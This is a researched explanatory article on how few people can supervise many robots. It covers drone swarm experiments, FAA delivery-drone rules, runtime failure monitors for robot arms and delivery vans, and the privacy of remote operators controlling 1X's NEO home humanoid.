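One person can handle 100 robots that each need 20 seconds of help at a time only if every robot can run by itself for 33 minutes, according to the basic formula. The drones at Fort Campbell couldn't stay in the air that long. The commander managed because one order could send out a whole group. If a group of 15 robots needs no more attention than a single robot did in the first example, one person can supervise seven groups, or 105 robots.

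*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) took this idea further in an earlier OFFSET exercise. The user marks regions of interest on a tablet, and each robot adjusts its path so that, over time, the swarm covers those regions more thoroughly. The user doesn't assign robots to places. If communication fails, each robot can continue by itself.

Someone who steers a robot needs to see its camera picture quickly, while someone who sets goals needs to know which robots are working on which goal, how far they have got, how many are still available and how old the information is. The Fort Campbell interface showed robots working on the same task in the same colour, listed the tactics in progress at the commander's left and kept a running count of available vehicles in view. A synthetic voice announced failed tactics. The interface showed no live video because the team had tried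 it in earlier exercises and found the pictures too poor and the network too slow.

On this display, a commander can see that a group has stopped moving or that a whole tactic has failed. But if one robot misreads a tag, the map shows the wrong symbol and the commander has no picture to check it against. The tags made such mistakes unlikely in the exercise. Adams and colleagues expect that a system that had to recognise real objects would make more mistakes, and that showing the software's confidence might add to the commander's work.

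In another DARPA programme, for robots exploring underground, a supervisor caught this type of error. According to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), one team had designed its robots to need very little human involvement. At the first trial, its sole supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong objects or locations. The team later let the supervisor send a robot to a chosen spot or drive it with a joystick. The supervisor's workload grew with the fleet until the team improved the tools for overseeing the robots remotely.

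Controlling robots individually is useful but demands a lot from the supervisor. One Fort Campbell commander felt "red lined" when he or she had to pick robots by hand because the dispatcher did not reliably keep simulated and real drones apart. Starting a real drone by mistake could have injured the crew in the launch area. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) reports earlier work in which people performed better when they could both set the goal and control individual robots. Together, these findings suggest that an interface should let the supervisor control robots in groups most of the time and individually when necessary.

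This kind of supervision depends on current data. On the windy afternoon of 17 November, the commander launched the mission plan at 1:31 pm, and drones of one older model began falling almost at once. The interface was not receiving their positions. The commander restored the data at about 1:35 and began trying to recall every drone of that model at 1:37. A group recall suited a fault that affected a whole model, but the commander couldn't use it for the first few minutes. On another occasion, the position data fell at least half a minute behind, and the other commander described the team as "flying blind".

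### Delivery drones and their pilots

Adams sees delivery as a natural use for this research. She told Oregon State University that large-scale delivery will require one person to be responsible for a very large number of drones, and called the Fort Campbell results a first step rather than a final solution.

Under the standard rules of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a pilot may fly only one small drone at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. A 2025 *Certificate of Waiver* lets pilots at Wing, Alphabet's delivery company, take charge of "more than one" small drone at once. Another FAA waiver from that year, which names the same contact, also allows flights beyond the pilot's sight and over people and moving vehicles. The FAA grants these waivers company by company, so the United States has no single supervision ratio for delivery drones.

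The requirement that pilots be able to see their drones is a separate restriction. A delivery company needs a Part 135 air carrier certificate, and an exemption or waiver to fly where the pilot can't see the drone, according to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*. Pilots who don't need to see their drones can work far away from them. An FAA letter describes a plan by UPS Flight Forward, UPS's drone subsidiary, to move its pilots to a centre in Kentucky and have them fly drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio from there.

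### Part 108

On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace these individual permissions. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* ("beyond visual line of sight") lists package delivery among the permitted uses. Drones would fly no higher than 400 feet (about 120 metres), from designated sites with controlled access, in areas the FAA had approved for each company.

The proposal largely replaces the pilot with two new roles. An operations supervisor is responsible for the company's flights as a whole, and a flight coordinator oversees drones in the air. The drones fly themselves. A coordinator can give a simple command, such as to return or land, but does not steer by hand. Under the test that Shi and colleagues propose for cars, such a command is closer to assistance than to remote driving, because the drone's software still works out how to carry out the command.

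Short commands reduce interaction time and so raise the fan-out, but they also limit what a coordinator can do about a hazard the software has missed, such as a crane. The coordinator can end the flight but can't guide the drone around the crane. Ending a flight is also riskier than stopping a car at the kerb, since the drone must come down somewhere.

The most disputed part of the proposal would, in some circumstances, require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to give way to a drone, as Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. This would not apply to aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, in busier controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. A coordinator with many drones can't watch the sky around each of them, so avoiding a collision depends on the drone's equipment and on both aircraft following the rules.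 The FAA reopened this part of the proposal for public comment in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

Part 108 was still not in force in early December 2026. The White House office that reviews federal regulations had held the final version since 10 July, and the FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until a final rule takes effect, companies need waivers and exemptions, and the proposed roles and limits may change.

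### What ratio the experiments support

Rearranging the fan-out formula shows what a company would have to prove to justify a given ratio of robots to supervisors. For illustration, the table uses a 10-second wait and then a 20-second solving time for each problem.

| Drones per person | Time each drone must fly between problems |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 9.5 minutes |
| 50 | 24.5 minutes |
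| 100 | 49.5 minutes |

If a delivery takes ten minutes, a person with 20 drones can help each one about once per trip. With 50 drones, most trips must finish without help. A reliable drone on a familiar route may well do so, because delivery is simpler than the Fort Campbell mission, where robots were deliberately disabled as part of the scenario and the commander had to keep inventing new tasks. For routine flights, one person could therefore plausibly supervise far more drones than the one to 12 robots per person in the older experiments.

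High ratios of drones to people are much harder to justify when the person is supposed to notice problems. A coordinator watching 50 drones with few alarms has the same difficulty as Uber's safety driver, who rarely had to intervene, but with 50 machines to watch instead of one. In Cummings and Mitchell's study, supervisors with only four drones missed problems for more than four minutes on average. At high ratios, the drone or separate software has to raise the alarm, and a regulator should count on the person to respond to alarms rather than to find faults.

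Events at Fort Campbell also suggest what a test for a high ratio of drones to supervisors should include. Drones of one model began falling within minutes of each other, probably because of the wind, while the commander's display was not receiving their positions. Either problem could affect a delivery fleet over a single city. An applicant could show the FAA how its coordinators perform when ten drones need to land at once, and how many planted faults they notice during routine operations. The OFFSET workload scores and a record of uneventful flights don't measure either of these.

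## Software monitors that call a human when a robot may be failing

A coordinator with 50 drones can't watch them all closely, so something else has to decide which drone needs attention. Waymo leaves that decision to each car's driving software. This works only if a robot can detect its own failures, and robots that run on neural networks often can't. Engineers therefore add a separate runtime monitor, which can raise an alarm or stop the robot.

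### Why the network may not notice

Many recent robot arms run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and produces the arm's next movements. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for these models, cites VLA success rates of 80 to 90 per cent on tasks seen in training and 30 to 60 per cent on new ones.

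A VLA produces a movement for every picture it receives, however unfamiliar. In two of SAFE's simulated examples, the gripper missed the object and the arm made the placing movement anyway. The network had probably learned that placing follows grasping, and nothing made it check that the grasp had worked.

In tests on a real robot arm, the network was about as confident when it failed as when it succeeded, so a monitor needs some other basis for deciding when to call a person. Some VLAs build each movement from a series of tokens and assign a probability to each, so low probabilities could signal trouble. *SAFE* tested four measures of this kind using ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The best measure reached 59 per cent on familiar tasks and 54 per cent on new ones.

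### Checking messages against written rules

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a widely used platform that lets a robot's separate programs, such as those controlling navigation and the arm, exchange messages. The tool ROSMonitoring places a monitor between these programs. The monitor intercepts each message and passes it to a checker, which compares it with rules engineers have written.

The monitor can block a message that breaks a rule, or let it through and report it. According to *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024), when the monitor lets the message through, it publishes a warning with as much information as possible about the broken rule. Other software can react to the warning, and a company could also forward it to a human overseer.

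Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, extended ROSMonitoring to long-running tasks such as driving to a destination. They tested it in simulation on a wheeled robot with an arm, using three rules. The robot may start driving only with its arm folded or in a carrying position. While it drives, the monitor blocks new arm movements and orders to open the gripper. In one scenario, the robot was carrying a box when it was ordered to open its gripper two metres into a five-metre drive. It dropped the box when run without the monitor, but kept the gripper closed and drove on when the monitor was running. The navigation and arm programs had both worked as designed, but neither tracked what the other was doing.

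The program that sent an order waits for a reply, so to block the order the monitor must send a refusal rather than just delete the message. If the arm has already accepted the order, the monitor must cancel it, because hiding the arm's progress reports would not stop the arm. Checking also slows the robot's programs, which wait for each decision. In a benchmark of very short tasks, the monitor typically added between 5 and 17 milliseconds per task. That delay hardly matters for a drive across a room, but a run of 400 short tasks took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9.

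Written rules cover only what their writers anticipated. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) generates monitors automatically for a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear waste store, but engineers first have to write a contract for each part of the rover's software. Rules can also check only what appears in the robot's messages. These include joint positions and gripper orders, but no message reports that the mushroom is slipping. A VLA receives pictures and sends movements, and each movement may be permissible even when the robot is failing at its task.

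*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a layer of rules and monitoring outside a robot's planning software in 1,000 randomised simulation trials. The layer intercepted 96 per cent of unauthorised actions, but when conditions drifted during a task, the robot still carried on unsafely in 22 per cent of cases. These results suggest that it is easier to block an unauthorised action than to notice when an authorised one is going wrong.

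### One alarm in a delivery van

The Connected Dependability Cage, developed at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, links a monitor in a vehicle to a remote control centre. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues designed it for an electric parcel van that drives itself to meet a postman between delivery rounds (*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, 2023).

In this version, the onboard monitor, later named the function monitor, checks two requirements: the van must not hit a stationary obstacle, and its cameras must deliver usable pictures. To check for obstacles, the monitor uses the van's speed and steering angle to calculate a safe zone around it, based on its braking path. This zone has an inner "clear zone" and a wider "focus zone". The monitor then looks for obstacles inside the safe zone with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. To check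 the cameras, it measures how sharp each picture is.

Suppose the van reaches a point where the road narrows. The lidar detects something inside the focus zone, and the monitor triggers an emergency stop. The operator's screen in the control centre shows that the van has made an emergency stop, that the focus zone is occupied and that the camera pictures are valid. It also shows the live pictures and a drawing of the van from above, with the two zones and the lidar points around it.

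The operator judges that the van can get through and selects "limited autonomous driving". This lowers the van's speed and shrinks the safe zone, so the edges of the gap no longer trigger a stop and the van can steer itself through. Aniculaesei and colleagues treat responsibility as shared in this mode, because the weaker safety criteria require the operator to watch carefully. Once the van is past, the operator can restore full autonomy.

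Other alarms need different responses. If children run into the road after a ball, the operator waits until they have left and then lets the van continue. If leaves cover the front camera, the operator can't clear them remotely, so he or she asks the postman to remove them.

The van never releases its own emergency stop. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (2023) describes the same arrangement, in which only the remote operator may choose what the vehicle does next. This prevents the van from setting off again when its software wrongly classifies the situation as safe. But if the operator is busy, the van stays where it stopped, as some of Waymo's taxis did in the San Francisco blackout.

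Aniculaesei and colleagues first tried the system on a model car indoors and then on a full-size van on a test track in Braunschweig. They drove the van towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the safe zone until the van always stopped at least a metre short. After they filtered out stray lidar points, the van also completed several laps without a needless stop. They covered a camera with cloth to tune the sharpness check. These trials showed that the parts could work, but the team did not run the whole delivery scenario on the track or measure how well the monitor works with moving obstacles.

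### A car poster and a person lying in the road

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) changed the function monitor to compare the objects that different neural networks detect. It considers only objects inside the safe zone, because networks often disagree about distant objects that pose no immediate danger. They also added an anomaly monitor, which checks whether a scene resembles the networks' training data. When either monitor raises an alarm, the car saves its sensor data for retraining. If the car can't resolve the problem itself, the system alerts an operator, who can change the driving mode, drive the car remotely or send somebody to it.

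The team tested both monitors in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. In one test, they put a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar network registered only scattered points. The function monitor detected the mismatch and triggered an emergency stop. The full design has several networks vote and discards the one that disagrees. A vote between only two networks can't resolve a disagreement, so stopping was the sensible response.

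In the other test, a person lay in the road. The training data included pedestrians but none lying down, so the anomaly monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. After the team retrained the perception network on the recording, the network recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. This result doesn't show how the network would handle somebody lying in a different position on another road. Without the alarm, the driving software also has to brake for the pedestrian on its own.

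Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately and reported no rates of missed or false alarms. They had not yet validated a planned switch to simpler perception software that uses no AI. The false-alarm rate matters especially for the anomaly monitor, because unfamiliar scenes are often harmless, like the paper's example of a cyclist doing a wheelie. If a city produces dozens of such scenes a day for each car, one operator can't serve many cars.

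### Reading the network's internal features

Researchers have tried to detect failures in robot arms that run on VLAs by reading the network's internal features, the numbers it computes between receiving a picture and producing a movement. *SAFE* found that in some simulated tasks, the features of failing runs gathered in one region, even when the tasks were different. Its detector, a small second network, computes a failure score from these features at each step. It learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures, and adds less than a millisecond of computing time.

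The real-world test used a Franka arm and 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. The detector trained on ten of the tasks. Its ROC-AUC, averaged over five splits, was 87 per cent on those tasks and 64 per cent on the other three. It detected failures on familiar tasks much better than the network's own confidence did. On new tasks, it still rated a failed run as less likely to fail than a successful one more than a third of the time. The drop between familiar and new tasks was smaller in simulation, from 81 to 78 per cent. *SAFE* suggests that failures in the real tasks were too varied to share a common pattern.

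The warning time also varied. With one VLA in simulation, the detector flagged 40 per cent of failures after the first step. The arm had hardly moved by then, so the detector had probably recognised a situation in which the VLA tends to fail. In two examples from the real arm, the alarm came only after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tried to get earlier warnings by training their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the failure. They tested it on 399 runs of a Kinova arm doing eight tabletop tasks, and 254 of the runs failed. An alarm counted only if it came no later than the failure. Averaged over false-alarm rates from zero to 40 per cent, VLA-TuG caught 48 per cent of failures in time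 on familiar tasks and 26 per cent on new ones. SAFE's method caught 45 and 25 per cent respectively.

Flagging runs at random from the start would catch about 20 per cent of failures on the same measure. Early warning on a real robot with a new task was therefore only slightly better than guessing, though these figures are noisy because there were few runs. Results were better in simulation, where monitoring caught 39 to 48 per cent of failures on new tasks in time.

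*FailureSpot* (2026) also uses the timing of failures and trains on labels for individual moments. Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt its detector from the paper's description because the code was not public. The rebuilt detector gave less early warning than SAFE's method in four of five simulated settings with new tasks, but it may perform worse than the original.

Even a perfect early alarm may leave a person too little time. On the Kinova arm, the average missed grasp happened 4.7 seconds into a run, and a remote overseer could easily need that long to understand the scene. In Podolinsky and colleagues' demonstrations, the software therefore pauses the arm when the score crosses the threshold. In one demonstration, the software paused the arm as it was about to miss a mushroom, a correction moved it towards the mushroom, and the arm completed the grasp. Pausing gives an overseer time to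 think, but it is less suitable for a car in traffic than for an arm above a table.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A detector raises an alarm only when its failure score crosses a threshold. Most of these detectors set the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only a set of successful runs.

Take 19 successful runs and write down the highest failure score in each. Sort the 19 scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the 18th. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it comes 19th or 20th, so the chance of a false alarm is

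2 ÷ 20 = 10%.

For *n* successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the *k*th-lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

SAFE uses a threshold that changes during the run, because scores can drift even when all goes well. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of the successful runs plus a margin. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a detector tested on six real-world tasks, uses a constant threshold because its runs differ too much in length to compare moment by moment.

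The method guarantees that at most 10 per cent of successful runs will raise an alarm at any point. The guarantee doesn't cover failed runs, so a detector that gave random scores could meet it and still be useless. The 10 per cent is an average over all the sets of runs that one might have collected, and a particular set of 19 runs may give a higher rate. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which tracks the objects in a scene and how they relate, leaves out the correction for sample size (the "+ 1" in the formula above) and describes its error level as approximate.

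### When the environment changes

The ranking argument works only if the new run could just as well have been one of the original 19. Suppose a company sets the threshold in a bright kitchen and then sells the robot to someone with a dim one. If poor light raises the score of every run a little, successful runs will land in the top two places more often than two times in 20. The guarantee no longer applies, and the method does not alert the company.

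Podolinsky and colleagues measured the effect in simulation. They gave VLA-TuG the same kind of moving threshold as SAFE, set it using familiar tasks, and then tested it on new ones.

| Permitted false-alarm rate | False alarms on familiar tasks | False alarms on new tasks | Failures caught in time on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 14.9% | 26.3% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 30.7% | 47.0% |
| 30% | 27.8% | 54.1% | 67.3% |
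| 40% | 38.7% | 74.0% | 80.2% |

At the 40 per cent setting, the detector flagged about three-quarters of the successful runs and four-fifths of the failures, so its alarms were almost no help in telling the two apart. *SAFE* also raised too many false alarms, exceeding its permitted rate in three of five sets of tests, including those on the real arm.

One remedy is to set no threshold when the evidence is too weak. Podolinsky and colleagues use a method that sets one only if it can be shown, with 90 per cent confidence, to keep false alarms within a limit and catch a minimum share of failures in time. When they permitted 20 per cent false alarms, the method set no threshold in seven of 14 simulated tests. In the other seven, the limit always held on familiar tasks, and it held on new tasks in five. When no threshold can be set, a company at least learns of the problem before it deploys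 the robot. The method could not be used on the real arm, which provided only 12 to 14 successful runs for each threshold.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) instead vary the conditions deliberately, adding clutter and unfamiliar objects and rewording the instructions. They use these runs both to train the detector and to set its threshold. On a Franka arm with one VLA, the detector's ROC-AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.55 for SAFE's method. They calculate ROC-AUC differently from SAFE, so these figures aren't comparable with SAFE's own. The approach should make a detector more robust to the changes its developers thought of, but a robot in a home will also encounter changes they didn't think of.

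### What false alarms cost

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and fails in 5 per cent of them. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the successes. Of the 50 failures, it catches 45 and misses five. Of the 950 successes, it flags 95. The overseer receives 140 calls, and the share that are real is

45 ÷ 140 ≈ 32%.

More generally, if *p* is the share of runs that fail, *c* the share of failures caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of real calls is

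*p* × *c* ÷ (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Podolinsky and colleagues use this formula to tell users how far to trust an alarm. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, they guarantee that about 71 per cent of alarms are real. But about 58 per cent of their simulated runs failed, which would be unacceptable in a commercial robot. If only 5 per cent of runs failed, the same error rates would guarantee that just 8 per cent of alarms are real.

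As a robot improves, a larger share of its alarms will therefore be false. If the robot in the first example improves until it fails in 1 per cent of runs, the detector makes 108 calls, nine of them for real failures. An overseer who finds nothing wrong in 11 calls out of 12 may start dismissing them after a glance, as Uber's safety driver stopped watching a car that seldom erred. To prevent this, the company would have to keep reducing the false-alarm rate as the robot improves.

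False alarms also reduce the number of robots one person can serve (the fan-out). If each run lasts five minutes and each call takes one minute, the 1,000 runs in the first example take 5,000 minutes and the calls take 140. One person could then serve at most about 36 robots, compared with about 111 without false alarms. Answering 140 calls is still far less work than watching all 1,000 runs.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a failure would do. A robot that drops a mushroom can pick it up again, so it may be better to miss some failures than to call someone every few minutes. For a robot carrying a pan of hot oil, it may be worth making 20 needless calls to get one that prevents a burn. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, which could help a company decide whether the robot should retry, stop or call a person. On the real arm, however, its first prediction for a new task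 was only 8 per cent better than always naming the most common type.

### Sharing a few people among learning robots

Robotics researchers were rationing human help before VLAs became common. In a family of methods called DAgger (dataset aggregation), a person corrects a robot and the robot learns from the corrections. ThriftyDAgger, which Ryan Hoque and colleagues published in 2021, lets the robot ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar or the robot seems unlikely to succeed, and adjusts the thresholds for asking to fit a budget for human interventions. Fleet-DAgger extended the idea in 2022 to many robots with few people. It ranks the robots by how much they need help and assigns people to those at the top, rather than on a first-come, first-served basis.

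In this approach, the person who answers a call rescues the robot and also produces training data that should reduce later calls. The Connected Dependability Cage uses its recordings in a similar way.

Detectors from this line of work have not always transferred to general-purpose robots. *SAFE* tested a measure from a 2024 fleet-learning paper by Huihan Liu and colleagues, which compares a robot's current state with clusters of earlier ones. The measure scored 50 per cent on new tasks with the real Franka arm, the same as guessing. SAFE and its successors try to handle new tasks better by learning from many tasks at once.

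### How independent the monitor is

A monitor helps most when it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the robot. SAFE's detector shares both the VLA's camera and its network. If the camera doesn't show a pane of glass, the network's features may look much like those of a successful run. The detector also depends on one version of the network. Two versions of the same VLA, trained for different arms, had such different internal features that each needed its own detector. A software update could therefore require a new detector too.

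The failure detector in *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate network, trained largely on video, instead of the VLA's internal features. This network predicts what should happen if the arm carries out its planned movements, and a second network uses the predictions to judge whether the run is heading for failure. In the three real-robot settings where the detector outperformed competing methods, its ROC-AUC was between 87 and 93 per cent. One of those settings was a single toy-picking task, so that result shows little about new tasks. The detector uses the robot's camera images, so it shares their blind spots.

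Using different kinds of sensor gives more protection. The poster in the car park misled the camera-based network but not the one that used lidar. But the anomaly monitor in the same tests used only the colour camera. A camera and a lidar can also both miss clean glass, and then both networks would classify the way as clear. The ultrasonic sensor that Malakhi Hopkins is developing would help in this case.

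ROSMonitoring runs separately from the programs it checks but relies on their messages. If a faulty joint sensor reports that an extended arm is folded, the monitor will allow the robot to drive. The robot's commands also pass through the monitor, so a fault in the monitor could block a safe movement.

A monitor on separate hardware can send commands that conflict with those of the system it checks. Volvo's emergency braking could have served as an independent check on Uber's software in Tempe, but Uber switched it off, partly because the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. A company that adds a monitor must therefore decide in advance which system's commands take priority. In the parcel van, the monitor can always stop the vehicle, and only a person can let it move again.

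## Remote operators inside the home and the NEO humanoid

NEO is a humanoid robot that 1X, a company with Norwegian roots and a factory in California, sells to households. Anyone who helps it remotely sees a family's medicines, post and children, whereas the parcel van's operator sees a public street. 1X opened pre-orders on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 for early delivery or $499 a month for later delivery. The robot is 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg. 1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*, lists four microphones and two 8.85-megapixel fisheye cameras, each with slightly more pixels than a 4K television.

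### What NEO does alone and what an operator does

According to the launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), NEO is supposed to open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights by itself from the first day. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can book a session with a company employee called a "1X Expert". 1X describes this person as guiding or supervising the robot, but Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* says the employee wears a virtual reality headset and teleoperates it. Moving the robot's arms this way is control rather than guidance, even though NEO's software presumably still keeps it upright.

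In this form of help on request, the owner makes the request, usually in advance. That suits chores that can wait, such as laundry, but it doesn't address hazards that arise while NEO is working by itself. 1X presents its Experts as help with unfamiliar chores, not as safety monitoring.

The owner can also monitor NEO through an app and steer it with their own headset, so a relative could do the Expert's job instead of a stranger. But whoever has the app can also use NEO's camera to follow the rest of the family around the house.

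### Deliveries and evidence by late 2026

1X promised the first deliveries for 2026, mainly in the United States. It says customers reserved its entire first-year production capacity within five days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that by the time the factory was in full production, 1X planned to reach private customers by the end of the year.

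In September 2026, Eide and Holt (2026) wrote in *ARC* that 1X "is shipping" NEO, but on 3 November Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called the robot "upcoming". They could both be right if the robots had gone only to staff. In 1X's *NEO Factory*, the chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes expanding home tests with employees until the product is ready for a general audience. By 3 November, some employees were also using a detached NEO head to run their televisions and other equipment at home.

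1X's launch statement and product page don't give the share of chores that operators do. Børnich has admitted that operators will do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. The clearest outside evidence is a single session more than a year ago, around the time of the launch, in which a *Wall Street Journal* reporter had NEO try tasks such as fetching water from a fridge and loading a dishwasher. NEO did none of them autonomously, Fortune (2025) reported.

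1X has since announced that NEO is starting to learn on its own. In July 2026 it showed the robot's new hands screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes. According to 钟 (2026) in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, which cites a *WIRED* interview, engineers had programmed some of those movements in advance or controlled them remotely. The same article puts 1X clearly behind its rival Figure, whose robot had washed dishes autonomously earlier in the year using Helix 02 software. That comparison is based on demonstrations each company chose, so a buyer can't learn from it how often either robot would need help in an ordinary kitchen, or what Figure's staff would see there.

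Remote work is also expensive, because during a session one operator serves one robot. If 10,000 robots each had an hour of help a day, 1X would need 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts every day. A subscriber who used 30 such hours a month would be paying

$499 ÷ 30 ≈ $16.60

an hour, which has to cover the operator's wages and the robot as well. (The hours are invented. The price is 1X's.) So 1X has a strong commercial reason to make its operators unnecessary, and the way to do that is to record what they do.

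### The controls, one by one

Reporters have mostly relayed 1X's promises about privacy without testing them, and their accounts don't always agree.

Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) reports that operators are based in the United States and cannot take control without the owner's approval. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes an app in which the owner sets the hours when operators may connect. Approving a time window is weaker than approving each session as it starts, because a friend may drop in during a window that the owner set a week ago. Børnich told the *Wall Street Journal* that people who buy NEO are "OK with that social contract", but the owner also consents on behalf of children, guests and cleaners, who did not buy the robot.

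The owner can mark areas as off limits. Ynetnews gives bedrooms and bathrooms as examples and says the ban applies while a person is controlling the robot, whereas The Robot Report describes places where the robot never goes. If the ban applies only during remote control, NEO could still enter the bathroom by itself with its cameras running and no operator to notice if something went wrong. Under either version, a robot in the hallway can see through an open bedroom door, so the ban would also have to cover what the cameras capture.

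Accounts of the blurring differ too. Unpublished says that 1X blurs people in the home, while Ynetnews says that it blurs the faces of those who don't want to appear. Software has to detect a person before it can blur them, and anyone it misses stays visible. If the robot does the blurring, the unblurred video never has to leave the house. If 1X does it on the way to the operator's headset, the operator sees less but the company still receives everything.

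NEO's "ear rings", two lights on its head, change colour while an operator is active. People in the same room can notice this if they know what the colours mean, though 1X also uses the lights to show battery level and attention. The lights can't show that someone may view the recording later.

Some of the limits concern physical harm. According to Road to VR, Børnich says that NEO can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. To enforce this rule, either the software has to recognise a hot pan or the operators have to see it clearly. The soft body and covered joints offer protection that doesn't depend on recognising a hazard, which matters more when control is remote. With the 202-millisecond delay that Testouri and colleagues measured for their car, a NEO walking at its normal 1.4 m/s would be about 28 cm ahead of where the operator sees it. 1X also gives a head injury criterion below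 250, but the specification doesn't describe the test. This crash-test score is based on how sharply and for how long a head accelerates, and lower is safer. Despite its soft body, NEO is strong enough to lift 70 kg, according to 1X.

Børnich has acknowledged that a security breach is always possible, though 1X says it has several layers of protection. An intruder with an Expert's access to NEO could see and hear what happens inside the house, handle objects there, and possibly open the front door.

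### What happens to the recordings

1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before the launch, covers contact details, payments and browsing data from the company's website, but not video or sound from a robot. Even for website data, it sets no fixed storage period and instead lists criteria, including 1X's "business interest in keeping such information". 1X also promises to delete personal information it finds it has collected from children, unless the law requires the company to keep it. That promise would be much harder to keep with a robot in a family home than with an online shop.

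1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) refer buyers to the same policy. 1X provides the terms of sale, which might include rules for the robot's recordings, only at the time of purchase. Customers can cancel for a full refund until 14 days after 1X sends the invitation to buy, so they should have time to read the terms of sale.

The company holding the recordings may also get a new owner. *Softbank kan bli hovedeier i robotselskapet 1X* (Mehammer, 2026) reports that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, could become 1X's main owner in a deal that would value 1X at about 56 billion kroner. The website policy lets 1X transfer personal information as part of a merger or sale. If the rules for the robot contain a similar clause, a household would be trusting whoever owns 1X later, as well as the people who run it now.

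### An overseer who is also a teacher

While controlling NEO, the Expert keeps it from dropping plates or bumping into people, and each session also produces training examples. 1X describes this as "helping NEO learn while getting the job done". In the usual method, the company stores each camera image with the movement the operator made in response, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements from similar images.

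For safety alone, 1X could keep a few minutes of footage around each incident and delete the rest. Training requires whole sessions from many homes, kept for as long as they remain useful. The most useful moments for training are probably those a family would least want kept. DAgger methods use human corrections, which in a home come when the robot is about to break something or a child is in the way. Deleting a clip afterwards doesn't remove what a network has already learned from it.

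One operator watches the live session, but engineers may later choose clips from it, and someone may have to label those clips as successes or failures. The owner's approval of a session doesn't obviously extend to the engineers and labelers.

BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says householders can refuse certain kinds of data collection and sharing. According to Road to VR, Børnich presents privacy as a sliding scale on which NEO works better the more a household shares. He may well be right about the engineering, but 1X also decides how much performance a household gives up for privacy, and it benefits when households choose to share. Blurring people in the footage also makes it less useful to 1X, because a robot learning to hand somebody a cup needs examples that show people's hands.

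### How much an operator's picture can lose

A remote operator may not need a clear picture to do a task. Hubers, Andrulis and colleagues (2015) ran two user studies for *Video Manipulation Techniques for the Protection of Privacy in Remote Presence Systems*. In the first, participants completed observation tasks while watching a video that a robot had recorded as it explored an office. The video was manipulated in different ways, which led to fewer privacy violations. In the second, the filters protected privacy without making the remote user worse at the task.

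This is encouraging for a chore like loading a dishwasher, where a blurred face in the background makes no difference. But people keep more private things at home than in an office, and the participants in the first study knew what to look for, while danger in a home is often something the operator wasn't looking for.

*Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) presents a filter inside the robot's camera that hides sensitive objects as the camera records. The user sets the minimum probability that nothing sensitive gets through, which was 0.80 in the demonstrations. The filter's average success ratio was 0.97 across videos of different lengths and 0.94 across privacy rules of different complexity. The experiments tested whether robots could still do their visual tasks, but not how well a human operator could work with the filtered video.

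The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds when sessions add up. In one demonstration it was 0.81 for the complete operation, which allows up to a 19 per cent chance of a leak. Over five independent sessions with the same guarantee, the chance of at least one leak could be as high as

1 − 0.81⁵ ≈ 65%.

The success ratios suggest that the real rate may be much lower, but the yearly figure matters to a household that books weekly sessions.

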